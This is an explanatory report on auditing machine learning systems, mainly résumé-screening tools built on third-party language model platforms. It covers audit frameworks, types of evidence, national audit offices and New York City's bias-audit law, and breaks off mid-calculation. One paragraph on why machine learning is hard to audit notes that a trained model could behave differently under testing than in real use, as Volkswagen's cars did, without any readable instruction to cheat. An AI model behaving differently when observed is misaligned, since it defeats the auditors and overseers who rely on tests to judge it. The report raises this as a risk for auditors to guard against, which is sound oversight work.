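# Auditing machine learning systems, including systems built on third-party platforms

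## What an audit of a machine learning system is, and what it means to build on a platform

An audit of a machine learning system is a systematic check of the system, and of the organisation that runs it, against stated criteria. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the criteria and reports a conclusion. Accountants have long checked company books this way, but the practice is newer in machine learning. In 2022 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, found in *Auditing algorithms* that, outside heavily regulated sectors such as health and aviation, there were few rules about what an audit should contain and anyone could set up as an auditor. New York City had already passed a bill in November 2021 requiring yearly bias audits of AI hiring tools.

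Many of the systems that need auditing run on a platform, which is a model, cloud or machine learning service that one company, the platform vendor, supplies and other companies build on. For example, an employer that receives several hundred applications for a job might buy software to sort them. An application vendor built the software around a language model hosted by a platform vendor. For each applicant, the software sends the model the résumé, the job description and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the recruiter and the applicant normally don't see. The model returns a score and a few lines of reasons, and recruiters interview the applicants with the highest scores. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the finished system on real people. Both the employer and an applicant who never hears back might well want to know whether the score had anything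 to do with the job.

### The parts of an audit

The usual audit vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) apply to organisations of every kind, not to AI in particular. The auditee is the organisation, or part of an organisation, being audited. The criteria are the requirements against which the auditor judges the evidence, and ISO allows them to come from many sources, including laws, published standards and an organisation's own policies. Evidence is any verifiable record, statement of fact or other information relevant to the criteria. A finding is the result of comparing evidence with a criterion. The conclusion is the auditor's overall judgement, based on all the findings and the audit's objectives.

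Suppose the criterion is that an applicant's name must not change the score. The auditee is the application vendor. The evidence is a few thousand scores for pairs of résumés that are identical except for the name. The finding is whether the scores within a pair differ by more than an agreed margin, and the conclusion covers the product version and kinds of job tested. Without the criterion, the same experiment would still measure the difference in scores, but the auditor would have no standard to judge it by. For this reason, the DRCF regulators concluded that an audit without commonly agreed standards can offer advice but no assurance. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) lists technical specifications and voluntary ethical principles as possible criteria alongside legal requirements, and adds that these categories overlap because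 an auditor checking legal compliance relies mostly on technical tests.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) is a real counterpart to the résumé experiment. It tested whether language models' judgements of résumés respond to job-relevant qualifications, and whether they stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the name or the order in which candidates appear. An audit needs both tests, because a tool that gave every applicant the same score would pass any test of name bias. The study found little or no bias based on names, including Indian surnames associated with protected castes, in any model it tested. This result applies to the models as the researchers configured them, so an application vendor with a different system prompt would need its own test.

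Researchers often use "audit" to mean this kind of outside testing alone. Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box*, an interview with Danaé Metaxa, co-author of a 2026 book on the subject, describes an AI audit as a way to find out how a system works by probing it and measuring its outputs, without direct access to its internals. An auditor in the ISO tradition would also expect to read documents and talk to staff.

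### Evaluations, certificates and impact assessments

A model evaluation measures something about a model, such as how often it misreads a date of employment. It can be part of an audit, and *Audit Cards* (2025) uses "evaluation" to mean a test that someone runs on the model during an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes verification, which means confirming whether a claim is true. If the application vendor advertises 95% accuracy in reading résumés, measuring the accuracy is an evaluation, and checking the advertised figure against the measurement is verification. An audit may use both, but the auditor also has to explain what the results mean for the criteria.

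Much of what is called auditing only measures a system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on auditing AI systems beyond the model itself and concluded that the work looked more like evaluation than formal audit. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed a method instead of applying one, fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification, and most of the audits had no independent outside auditor. The review searched mainly academic databases, in November 2024, so it probably under-represents commercial audits.

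An audit can lead to a certificate, in which an approved body attests that a system met a standard. The certificate applies to a particular use and should be valid for a limited time. An impact assessment describes how a system might affect people, often before the system is in use, and organisations typically write their own. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes audits from such assessments by their outcome. An effective external audit has to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. The employer in the example might write an impact assessment before buying the screening software, and an auditor could use it a year later as evidence of which risks the employer had foreseen.

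### Who does the auditing

In an internal audit, an organisation checks itself. Its auditors can usually ask for anything, including code, training data and time with the engineers, which makes internal audit the best way to catch faults before release. But they may be reluctant to expose their colleagues' mistakes, a conflict of interest that Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, attribute to internal audits generally. How useful the result is to outsiders depends on the internal team's power and independence. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that "evaluation" is the better word when the product team itself does the checking.

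A customer can also audit its supplier, or pay someone else to do it, normally to check whether the supplier is keeping to the contract. Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, give the example of a public body that buys an AI product and wants a bias assessment. Such audits help with a problem that the DRCF regulators consider central to the subject: the developer of a system nearly always knows more about it than the buyer. But the customer has only the rights its contract gives it. The employer has a contract with the application vendor but may have none with the platform vendor.

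Independent third parties include certification bodies and regulators, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds journalists and non-profit groups. Their audits are the most likely to convince people who trust neither the buyer nor the seller. Their access varies widely. Britain's competition authority can legally demand data and code, while a reporter may have to create fake accounts and observe the results. Auditors can gain more access if the auditee pays them, but this makes them somewhat less independent, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods before moving between auditing and working for an auditee.

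Sources define the types of audit differently. ISO and Raji and colleagues call an audit "second-party" if a customer or other interested party carries it out or commissions it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses the term for an audit by a contractor working for the developer, such as a large consultancy. Benbouzid and colleagues extend it to audits by a different team in the same company. Cen and Alur call an auditor "external" if the auditee hired it, and reserve "third-party" for auditors the auditee did not hire. A consultancy that the application vendor pays to test the screening software may therefore be second-party, external or third-party, depending on whose definitions are in use. It is safer to ask who chose and paid the auditor than to rely on the label.

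### Why machine learning is harder to audit than ordinary software

If a payroll program applies the wrong tax rate, an auditor with access to the code can find the line responsible. Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that test suites, process audits and formal checks all work well when the logic is explicit. A machine learning model's behaviour comes instead from millions or billions of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training to fit data. In a hiring model, these parameters contain no readable rule for how much a two-year gap in employment should count, so the auditor has to work that out by testing the model.

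Testing a model on a sample of inputs gives only statistical evidence of how it behaves. Certainty would require trying every possible input, which for a résumé screener means every résumé anybody might write. Language models can also give the same résumé different scores when it is submitted twice. One pair of résumés with different names therefore proves very little, and the auditor needs many pairs and repeated runs to tell bias from noise. The form of the question can also affect the results. Scoring candidates one at a time is a different task from ranking ten of them, so *Can AI Judge You?* treats the decision interface as something to test in its own right.

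Developers retrain some models every week or even every day, according to the DRCF regulators, and after retraining nobody can assume that the old performance figures still hold or that no new bias has appeared. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusion may be accurate when it is reached but misleading within days or weeks. Ordinary software also gets updates, and it can also be written to deceive testers, as when Volkswagen programmed its cars to behave differently in emissions tests than on the road. Scaramuzza and colleagues think the same deception is equally possible in a machine learning system, where it could be harder to find because a trained model need not contain any readable instruction to cheat.

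### The layers of a platform-built system

A system built on a platform has at least four layers. In the hiring example they look like this.

| Layer | What it contains | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | The computers, storage and network that the model runs on | The platform vendor, or a cloud company that it rents from |
| Model | The trained language model, any filters around it, and the software that answers requests | The platform vendor |
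| Application | The system prompt, the code that reads résumés, the ranking rules, the recruiter's screen | The application vendor |
| Deployment | The job description, the cut-off score, the recruiters and their decisions | The employer |

Faults can start in any layer or in the connections between layers. For example, the application might shorten long résumés to save money before sending them to the model. The model would score the text it received sensibly, the platform would record a successful request, and the employer would see a plausible ranking. But part of the work history of the applicants with the longest careers would be missing, and testing the model alone would not reveal this.

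Davis and colleagues call these integration failures. Their opening example is the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. An inadequately reviewed update to the control software and gaps in pilot training both contributed. Aviation has dedicated audits of how components work together, but AI mostly lacks them. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system.

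Building on a platform also means depending on a company that can change or withdraw the service. Davis and colleagues mention Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm that lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 downstream accounts, and the firm's only recourse was a Google Form.

### What each party can see

An auditor of such a system collects two kinds of evidence. Disclosed evidence is information that the auditee or a vendor provides and the auditor has not tested, such as a document describing how the platform vendor checked its model for bias. Examined evidence is information that the auditor produces by querying, inspecting or testing the system directly, as with the paired résumés. Some findings combine the two. If the application vendor exports a month of scores and the auditor calculates pass rates from them, the auditor is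 still relying on the vendor's claim that the export is complete. Brundage and colleagues base their scale of assurance levels partly on this distinction, with the lower levels relying more on what the company supplies.

Black-box access means being able only to send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Diakopoulos treats this as the minimum access needed to audit a model.

In the hiring example, the employer sees the applications, the scores and its own decisions. It probably cannot see the system prompt, and it may not know which model the product uses. The application vendor sees its own prompt and code and the model's outputs, but cannot inspect the model itself. The platform vendor can inspect the model and the infrastructure that runs it, but does not know who was hired. An auditor who wants to examine the whole process therefore needs information from all three. This seems to be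 rare, since only a quarter of the audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed discuss the involvement of outside vendors.

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company can be fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model, but this is too strong for some criteria. An auditor can determine whether men and women reached the interview stage at similar rates last year without examining the model, because the employer's own records reflect the combined effect of every layer. To determine why the rates differed, or whether they will stay the same after the platform vendor's next update, the auditor also needs evidence about the platform and the model, much of which will be disclosed by their suppliers.

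## The stages of an audit

Auditors of computer systems have long worked in three phases: planning, fieldwork and reporting. ISACA, their professional association, publishes a widely adopted version of this procedure. In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid and colleagues adapted the procedure to machine learning so that organisations could add models to the audits they already run. They kept the phases but changed much of the work within them. They also think the cycle should repeat continuously, because developers revise models so often.

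### Planning

The planning phase ends with an audit programme, which sets out what the auditor will examine and which skills the team needs. To write it, the auditor reads any earlier audit reports and maps the system onto a lifecycle model, a diagram of the steps a machine learning system goes through from first idea to daily use. The diagram in *Pragmatic auditing* has four phases: formalisation (deciding what the system is for and how to measure success), data management, model management and deployment. Each step has an owner who should produce a set of records, and the critical phases end in a documented decision to continue or stop. The auditor selects the steps that matter for the audit and lists the records to collect for each.

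For the hiring software, this exercise would show early that the application vendor trained no models. The platform vendor did most of the data and model management, possibly before the product existed. The middle of the diagram therefore covers work done by a company that may not be taking part in the audit.

The auditor then assesses the risks. This normally starts from a record of past failures, which machine learning mostly lacks. Benbouzid and colleagues instead go through the lifecycle step by step and ask what could go wrong at each. Their questions come from the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, which a European Commission expert group published in 2020. They put the questions in a database and linked each to the relevant steps. An auditor who selects the user-experience step, for example, gets questions about whether users understand the system's decisions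 and have had suitable training.

Auditors can carry knowledge of risks from one audit to the next. An auditor who found a screening product cutting off long résumés would check the same step in the next product. Benbouzid and colleagues would like organisations to share a database of such failures that records which safeguards failed, which worked and what each incident cost. They consider existing public lists of AI incidents to contain too little information for an audit.

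### Fieldwork

In the fieldwork phase, the auditor collects evidence and tests the system. Much of the disclosed evidence comes from datasheets, which describe a dataset and how it was collected, and model cards, which describe a trained model's intended uses and performance. The auditor can check both against evidence from their own examination.

Compliance tests check whether the developers built what they specified. If they specified that the hiring software uses the whole résumé, the auditor can submit a six-page résumé and see whether a qualification on the last page affects the score. Auditors also use this stage to check whether the developers measured quality in a suitable way, which is harder to judge. Benbouzid and colleagues count more than 20 measures of machine learning quality, and many of them conflict. Suppose that 10 of 500 applicants are suitable for a job. A vendor could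 truthfully advertise 98% accuracy for a useless tool that rejects everyone.

A system can pass a compliance test and still do harm that its specification doesn't cover. Benbouzid and colleagues cite COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict reoffending, as a case where meeting the specification may not have been enough. One remedy is for the developers to write a structured argument that the system is good enough to use, including their assumptions and evidence, which gives the auditor specific claims to challenge. Another is custom testing, in which auditors design tests that the developers did not think of. However, custom tests make audits harder to compare. If two auditors use different tests for bias on two hiring products, an employer choosing between the products learns little from comparing the reports.

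### Reporting and the next round

The reporting phase brings the results together and sets the conditions for the next audit. These can be a date or an event, such as a build-up of complaints or a move into a new social context. For example, an employer might have bought a hiring product for warehouse jobs and now use it to hire nurses. Complaints should include those from people the system judges, since they often have no say in its use. For a platform-built system, a change of the underlying model should also be a trigger. The auditor also has to make sure that the auditee acts on the recommendations before the next audit.

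Some tests can continue between audits. A system might calculate a fairness measure after every thousand decisions and record the result only when it falls below an agreed threshold. The next auditor then has evidence from real use, where the system can behave differently than it does under test conditions. In the hiring example, somebody would have to build this check into the application vendor's product, so the auditor would need to ask for it well before the next audit.

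### Two pilots and what they could not examine

Benbouzid and colleagues tried their procedure on two systems from members of etami, a consortium for trustworthy AI. The first recommends settings for a safety-relevant component, usually an electric actuator that moves a heavy object. The right settings depend on conditions such as the outside temperature and whether the object is on a slope, and engineers traditionally worked them out by hand. The software gives them a ranked list of settings, and they choose one and apply it themselves.

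This system was close to going on sale, and the auditors could no longer get the actual data and all the models from its development. They also found that nobody logged which option the engineers chose, so the supplier could not tell whether they were exercising judgement or simply accepting the top recommendation. The auditors suggested logging the choices and having other engineers check them later. They also suggested an experiment in which the software shuffles the list, to see whether engineers still pick the first item when a better one is further down. An employer could run the same experiment on recruiters.

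This finding was useful, but it concerned how people used the system, and the auditors learned much less about the model. Model management was one of the three phases they meant to emphasise, but their appendix lists the model's specification, training and validation as "not known".

The second pilot came too early rather than too late. GARMI is a research robot that helps older people with daily life and physical rehabilitation. The audit covered its vision system, which monitors the patient's face during exercises and stops the session if it detects pain. Ethicists had already studied the project in some depth, but there were still too few records of the work on data and models to audit the whole system. The main result was a list of things to document, including how the robot's handling of facial images complies with European data protection law. Benbouzid and colleagues see this as an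 argument for starting early, when gaps are cheaper to fill. This is plausible, but they give no figures for the saving.

The colours in the lifecycle diagram show how much of the system was audited. Blue steps were audited, and white steps could not be because data or records were missing. The extent of the blue area is called "audit coverage", by analogy with test coverage in software, which measures how much of a program its tests exercise. The main text uses yellow for steps that were not relevant, but the captions describe yellow steps as "expected but missing". Readers of an audit need to know which is meant, because a missing step may hide a fault, while an irrelevant one is harmless.

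Coverage also measures how many steps the auditor examined, not how thoroughly. A step turns blue whether the auditor read one document about it or ran ten thousand tests. For a system built on a third-party platform, it would make sense to add another colour for steps the auditor knows only from a vendor's documents.

Because both pilots ran into missing material, Benbouzid and colleagues want auditors to check whether a system is auditable before planning an audit. Some organisations restrict access to data and code, and others never kept the records. The pilots did not produce a list of criteria for this check, but for the hiring software an auditor could ask whether the employer's contract allows testing, whether the application vendor records which system prompt and model version produced each score, and whether the platform vendor will answer questions. A "no" to any of these would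 probably lead to a scope limitation, a part of the intended audit that the auditor cannot do because evidence or access is missing. It is much better to find this out before agreeing on the criteria and the fee.

### Auditing a product before its release

Organisations can avoid some of these gaps by auditing their own products during development. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, set out an influential procedure for doing this. They designed it because outside audits tend to come after a system has already harmed people. They borrowed from aerospace, medicine and finance, where auditors expect a paper trail, and described the resulting process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". It is called SMACTR, after the initials of its five stages.

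| Stage | Work | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Clarify the product's purpose and whom it could harm | The auditors' ethical review and social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Identify the people and components involved, and interview the staff | Stakeholder map, system map, interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and see what is missing | The auditors' checklist, plus model cards and datasheets, ideally from the product team |
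| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results and a chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the original aims and decide what to do | A joint plan for fixing problems, a history of the design and the audit report |

The auditors use a technique called failure modes and effects analysis across the stages. Engineers in other industries use it to list the ways a design could fail and what would follow from each failure. The auditors begin the list during mapping, use it to choose their tests and revise it when the results come in.

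The main example is a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth. According to its datasheet, 77.8% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. Tests might show that the detector works badly for under-represented groups, and the team could add more varied faces to the data or make the smile trigger optional. The other example is a tool that screens reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. The company might cancel that product after an audit.

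Both clients are imaginary, so the paper shows how the documents fit together but not whether the procedure works under commercial pressure. It also doesn't specify how large a difference in performance between groups is acceptable. Benbouzid and colleagues object that the organisation chooses its own ethical principles, and they doubt that such an audit can discover whether a system is really ethical.

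The procedure's strength is that internal auditors have authority. If a document is missing, they may be able to make the product team write it, or write it themselves. The application vendor's internal auditors could do this for the system prompt and the code that reads résumés, but they could not make the platform vendor write anything. Later frameworks have mostly kept the documents from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* and given outside auditors a larger role in checking them.

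### Auditing systems in government

National audit offices, which check how governments spend public money, face a similar problem when agencies buy AI from outside companies. In 2020 the offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a joint white paper on auditing machine learning, with a catalogue of risks and suggested audit methods. A spreadsheet tool helps auditors turn the catalogue into a questionnaire. The German office, the Bundesrechnungshof, says in its notice *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that the contents come from research, pilot projects and the offices' experience of auditing ordinary software.

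The white paper is written for public auditors who may not be machine learning specialists. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a summary from the Norwegian office, Beckstrom points out that much of the work resembles any other project audit. An auditor can ask whether the agency had a clear goal and whether anyone can maintain the model after the consultants leave. Other checks need some technical knowledge. For instance, a model's performance figures will probably be too high if developers test it on the data they used to train it.

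Britain's National Audit Office had encountered few machine learning systems in its own audits when it helped write the white paper. Its *How to audit artificial intelligence models* nevertheless warns that public bodies often lack the skills to build these systems and may buy a model without knowing how to maintain it or keep it within the law. It also advises auditors to learn the basics of cloud services, since much machine learning runs on them.

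Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, has since used the white paper, which the five offices updated in 2023, in an audit of four AI systems. Its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* combines the white paper with a framework from the Dutch audit office and adds questions about bought systems, such as whether the supplier has provided performance figures and enough information about its data sources, and whether the contract covers logging, changes to the system and continued support. The auditors rate each answer low, medium or high, worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and calculate a percentage for each ethical principle. A system with two highs and two lows under equal treatment scores 50%. This makes systems easy to compare, but the average can hide a serious failure. A hiring tool rated low for discrimination could still score well if its paperwork was excellent.

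The five offices and their Brazilian counterpart have followed the white paper with a newer catalogue and helper tool. The National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool* describes them as a playbook covering a system's full lifecycle, including change control and the monitoring of live systems. Both matter when a platform vendor can update a model that an agency is already using. The page describes the tool's purpose but reports no completed audits.

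Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, proposed a framework for national audit offices with specific guidance for generative AI. They think auditors should distinguish between systems an agency built and systems it bought, because a buyer has to secure technical documentation and access to the supplier's data.

Audit offices also examine how well governments have prepared for AI. SAI Israel (2026), the Israeli audit office, coordinated one such audit, which 12 European and neighbouring countries carried out jointly and finished in March 2026. This kind of audit can show that a ministry has no policy on buying AI, but it does not replace testing the software the ministry bought.

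### Auditing against a law

All of these procedures give the auditor or the auditee considerable freedom to choose the criteria. In 2024, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposed the criterion audit, which removes most of that freedom. It is meant to resemble a financial audit. An independent, trained auditor checks a system against public criteria from a law or standard and publishes at least part of the result.

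The procedure has five steps. The auditor first uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the system works. The auditee then submits documents to show that it meets each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion. In the third step, the auditor checks whether the documents are accurate, perhaps by reading communication logs or watching the auditee repeat a calculation. The audit ends with a published report and a certificate stating the outcome.

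The worked example is New York City's hiring law, whose main technical requirement is a set of impact ratios comparing how often a hiring tool selects people from different groups. If the software recommends 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. The paper turns the law into 14 criteria. Eight concern this analysis, and the other six cover whether the auditee has someone responsible for bias and whether it has assessed the risks properly.

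A risk assessment helps the auditor decide what to measure. Suppose it shows that recruiters rarely look past the first page of candidates. Being on that page then matters more than the score itself, so an auditor who calculated the ratios from scores alone would have measured the wrong thing.

An auditor can test the system directly or review tests that the auditee has run. The New York criteria are written for the second approach. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* defends this approach as more efficient and possibly more independent, since auditors may struggle to judge their own tests impartially, but concedes that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Reviewing the auditee's tests is also harder when the system is built on a third-party platform, because the application vendor can repeat its own calculation while the auditor watches but cannot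 repeat a test that the platform vendor ran on the model.

The criterion audit has had more commercial use than the other procedures here. Its designers work for a firm that has used it for paid audits under the New York law since 2022. They warn of "opinion shopping", in which companies look for the auditor most likely to approve of them, and say that little prevents auditors from making their audits easy to pass. The law also does not require a tool to pass its audit. The procedure's commercial use therefore shows that it is practical to carry out, but is weak evidence that it catches bad systems.

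### Grading how an organisation built its system

The most recent of these frameworks, presented in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), draws on both the internal procedure and the criterion audit. It is designed for outside experts who assess a system several times during its life. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues prefer the word "assurance" because they associate audits with looking for faults after release, and they want to help organisations improve. Their process still counts as an audit under the broader definition used here.

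The assessor first identifies the people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the communities that the system affects. Each person answers questions about the stages they were involved in, and the assessor collects data, code, models and documents. The assessor then grades each topic using a maturity matrix, a table that describes four levels of practice from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The process and the outcome get separate grades, because a team may have consulted everyone about how a tool would fit into their work and still have built one that doesn't fit.

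Finally, the whole system gets one of four grades. The lowest means that the assessor did not have enough access to do the evaluation. This is sensible because a company that withholds evidence gets a visible result instead of an unmarked gap in the report. It could still be harsh on an application vendor that shares everything it has but cannot give access to the platform vendor's model.

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private company, which had already shut it down. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. Interviews with 11 people revealed problems that testing the model would not have. Leaders had pushed for the document tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, and its designer described it as "building something that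 no one was asking for". Staff turnover had also left gaps in what people knew about both projects. The researchers concluded that, if an organisation can do only one assessment, the best time may be early on, while it is still deciding whether to build anything.

These early tests covered only half of the framework. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they could not really assess outcomes. They also interviewed six experts, most of whom found the framework comprehensive. Three suggested changes for companies that use another company's model, such as adding a role for "integrators" and skipping or replacing some stages. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. The accounting firm PwC, which might benefit from a market for such work, partly funded the research.

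### A short programme for the hiring software

None of these frameworks fits the hiring example exactly, but an auditor could combine parts of them. If the employer hired an independent auditor to examine the application vendor's product, the programme might look like this.

| Phase | Step | Vendor cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before planning | 1. Check that the contract allows testing and that records of scores, prompts and model versions exist | Application vendor and platform vendor |
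| Planning | 2. Agree on the criteria: an applicant's name must not change the score, and a relevant qualification must | None |
| Planning | 3. Map the four layers of the system and the owner of each step | Application vendor |
| Planning | 4. List what could go wrong at each step and rank the risks | None |
| Fieldwork | 5. Collect the system prompt, the product specification and any earlier bias tests | Application vendor |
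| Fieldwork | 6. Collect the model's documentation and its history of updates | Platform vendor |
| Fieldwork | 7. Compliance test: check that the model receives the whole of a long résumé | Application vendor |
| Fieldwork | 8. Custom test: submit résumés that differ only in the name or in one qualification, several times each | Application vendor, for a test account |
| Fieldwork | 9. Interview recruiters and compare their decisions with the scores | None |
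| Reporting | 10. Report the findings, the coverage of each step and the reason for every gap | None |
| Reporting | 11. Set the triggers for the next audit, such as a new model, a new prompt, a new kind of job or a run of complaints | Both vendors, to announce changes |

Seven of the eleven steps need help from a vendor, and three of those need help from the platform vendor, which may have no contract with the employer. The auditor should therefore send the requests to the platform vendor first, probably through the application vendor, and interview the employer while waiting for answers.

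If the platform vendor refuses to help, most of the programme can still go ahead, including the résumé tests in step 8. The employer might not hear when the model changes, so it could repeat a smaller version of those tests every month.

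## What evidence an audit needs

The rule that an applicant's name must not change the score can't be tested as it stands, because a language model's scores vary from run to run, and some pairs of résumés will get different scores whatever names they carry. Before collecting evidence, the auditor has to restate the rule as a claim that evidence could prove wrong.

### From a criterion to a list of evidence

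A testable claim specifies the version of the system, the cases covered, the measurement and the size of difference that counts as a failure. For the hiring software, it might be: "In version 4.2, for warehouse and nursing jobs, swapping a typically male name for a typically female one changes the average score by less than one point out of 100." The one-point margin is a judgement about what matters to applicants, so the auditor and the auditee should agree on it before either sees any results.

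The auditor then identifies what evidence would confirm the claim and what evidence would refute it. Different criteria require quite different evidence.

| Criterion | Testable claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A name must not change the score | Swapping the name changes the average score by less than one point | Scores for paired résumés, several runs each; the model version and system prompt in use |
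| A relevant qualification must change the score | Adding a required nursing licence raises the score of at least 95% of résumés | Scores for paired résumés; the job description; a nursing manager's view of what the job requires |
| Men and women must reach the interview at similar rates | Last year the lower rate was at least 80% of the higher one | The sex of each applicant; the employer's interview records |
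| Recruiters must use their own judgement | Recruiters open every résumé before rejecting it | Records of which résumés they opened; observation of recruiters at work; interviews |

Under *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, a criterion is usable only if the auditor can reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence obtainable during the audit. This applies to criteria about management too. To check that the auditee has someone responsible for bias, the framework requires proof that this person or team can influence changes to the product and carried out their duties before the audit began. Minutes of a meeting at which the person delayed a release might prove both points, while a job title on an organisation chart would prove neither.

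### How far each kind of evidence depends on the auditee

Examined evidence depends less on the auditee's word than disclosed evidence does, and some evidence falls in between. The table treats the application vendor as the auditee and orders evidence from least to most dependent on the vendor's word.

| Evidence | Example | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's test results | Scores for résumés that the auditor wrote and submitted | That the product treats the auditor's account like any customer's |
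| Observed practice | Watching recruiters work through a ranked list | That recruiters work the same way when nobody is watching |
| Decision records | The employer's list of who got an interview | That the employer, which has its own reputation to protect, kept a complete list |
| Data records | Applicants' details and scores, exported by the application vendor | That the vendor left nothing out and changed nothing |
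| Model versions | The vendor's list of which model it used in which month | That the list is right, which the vendor may know only from the platform vendor |
| Interviews | An engineer's account of how the team tested the system prompt | The engineer's memory and frankness |

The ranking of evidence can change with how the auditor obtains it. A test result in the vendor's sales brochure belongs at the bottom. If the vendor repeats the test while the auditor watches, the auditor no longer has to trust the vendor's arithmetic, but the vendor may still have chosen favorable data. Comparing two sources also helps. If the employer received 412 applications and the vendor's export contains 380, the auditor should ask about the other 32.

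Less independent evidence is sometimes more useful. The employer's decision records can show how real applicants fared last year, which the auditor's invented résumés cannot. Interviews are weak evidence of how a model behaves, but they may be the only way to learn why the team chose a cut-off score or that a relevant record exists.

### A trial of whether the evidence exists

An auditor can list all the evidence an audit needs and then find that much of it is unobtainable. *Audits for Trust* (Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck, 2025) sets out a framework for checking in advance whether the evidence is available. The framework was designed for learning analytics, which is software that uses student data to predict or improve how students learn, but little in it is specific to education.

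The framework has three parts. The auditor begins with verifiable claims about a system's validity (its predictions are right), its utility (it helps) or its ethics (it treats people properly and obeys the law). Each claim then needs evidence about the system, the model or the data, which can be documentation, logs or raw sources such as code. Finally, the auditor needs a way to validate the evidence, such as a programming interface for running tests, a monitoring tool or an explanation of individual predictions. A system is auditable for a given claim if all three parts are present.

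Fernsel and colleagues applied the framework to Moodle 4.3, a widely used open-source learning platform that can predict which students are likely to drop out of a course. They drew seven claims from Moodle's documentation and related publications and judged only three of them effectively auditable.

| Claim | Enough evidence? | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| The predictions are good enough for real use | No | No public test data |
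| Two measures of student engagement are valid signs of dropout risk | No | No studies supporting the measures |
| The system reduces dropout in online courses | No | No studies of its effect |
| Users know that AI made the prediction | Yes | The claim fails: the screens mention uncertainty but not AI |
| The people affected can decide whether to use the system | Yes | Partly true: administrators and teachers can, students apparently cannot |
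| The system complies with European data protection law | Yes | The documents say too little, so an auditor must read the code |
| It works equally well for students of all locations and incomes | No | No performance figures by group |

The auditable claims all concern features that somebody can check on a screen or in the code. Claims about whether the predictions are accurate, useful or fair need data from real students, which was missing. Auditors could not easily create artificial data, because Moodle calculates its predictions from many related records and has no way to import a ready-made table. Moodle's "evaluation mode" trains a model on some of a site's finished courses and tests it on the rest. But it reports only a couple of summary figures and does not keep the individual predictions, so an auditor cannot check the figures or break them down by group.

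Fernsel and colleagues call documentation the most essential evidence because it is the easiest to get and understand. Their trial also shows why auditors need more than documentation, since an earlier analysis of the code had found a 500 MB limit on training data that was missing from the documentation. They assessed only one system, once, and did not carry out the full audit. Still, Moodle publishes its code, and an application vendor that keeps its code and prompts secret would probably do worse in the same assessment.

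### A law that specifies the evidence

Few laws that call for AI audits explain what the auditor should collect. New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, is an exception. An employer may not use a tool without its yearly bias audit, which must come from an independent auditor, and has to publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation:

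**impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group**

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The auditor must also report how many people the calculation leaves out because their sex or race is unknown.

Some tools, including the hiring software in the example, give each applicant a score. For these tools, the rule replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. The scoring rate can miss disparities in whom the employer selects. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, the interview rates are 7% for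 men and 3% for women, a ratio of 0.43.

### How certain an impact ratio is

Suppose instead that a tool selects applicants directly, choosing 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. The tool appears to fall short of the usual benchmark, the four-fifths rule, under which American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

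As a description of what happened to these 2,000 people, 0.75 is exact. An auditor usually wants to know more than that, namely what ratio the tool would produce over the long run with similar applicants. A different 2,000 people would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard way to allow for this is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√(1/150 − 1/1,000 + 1/200 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.098.

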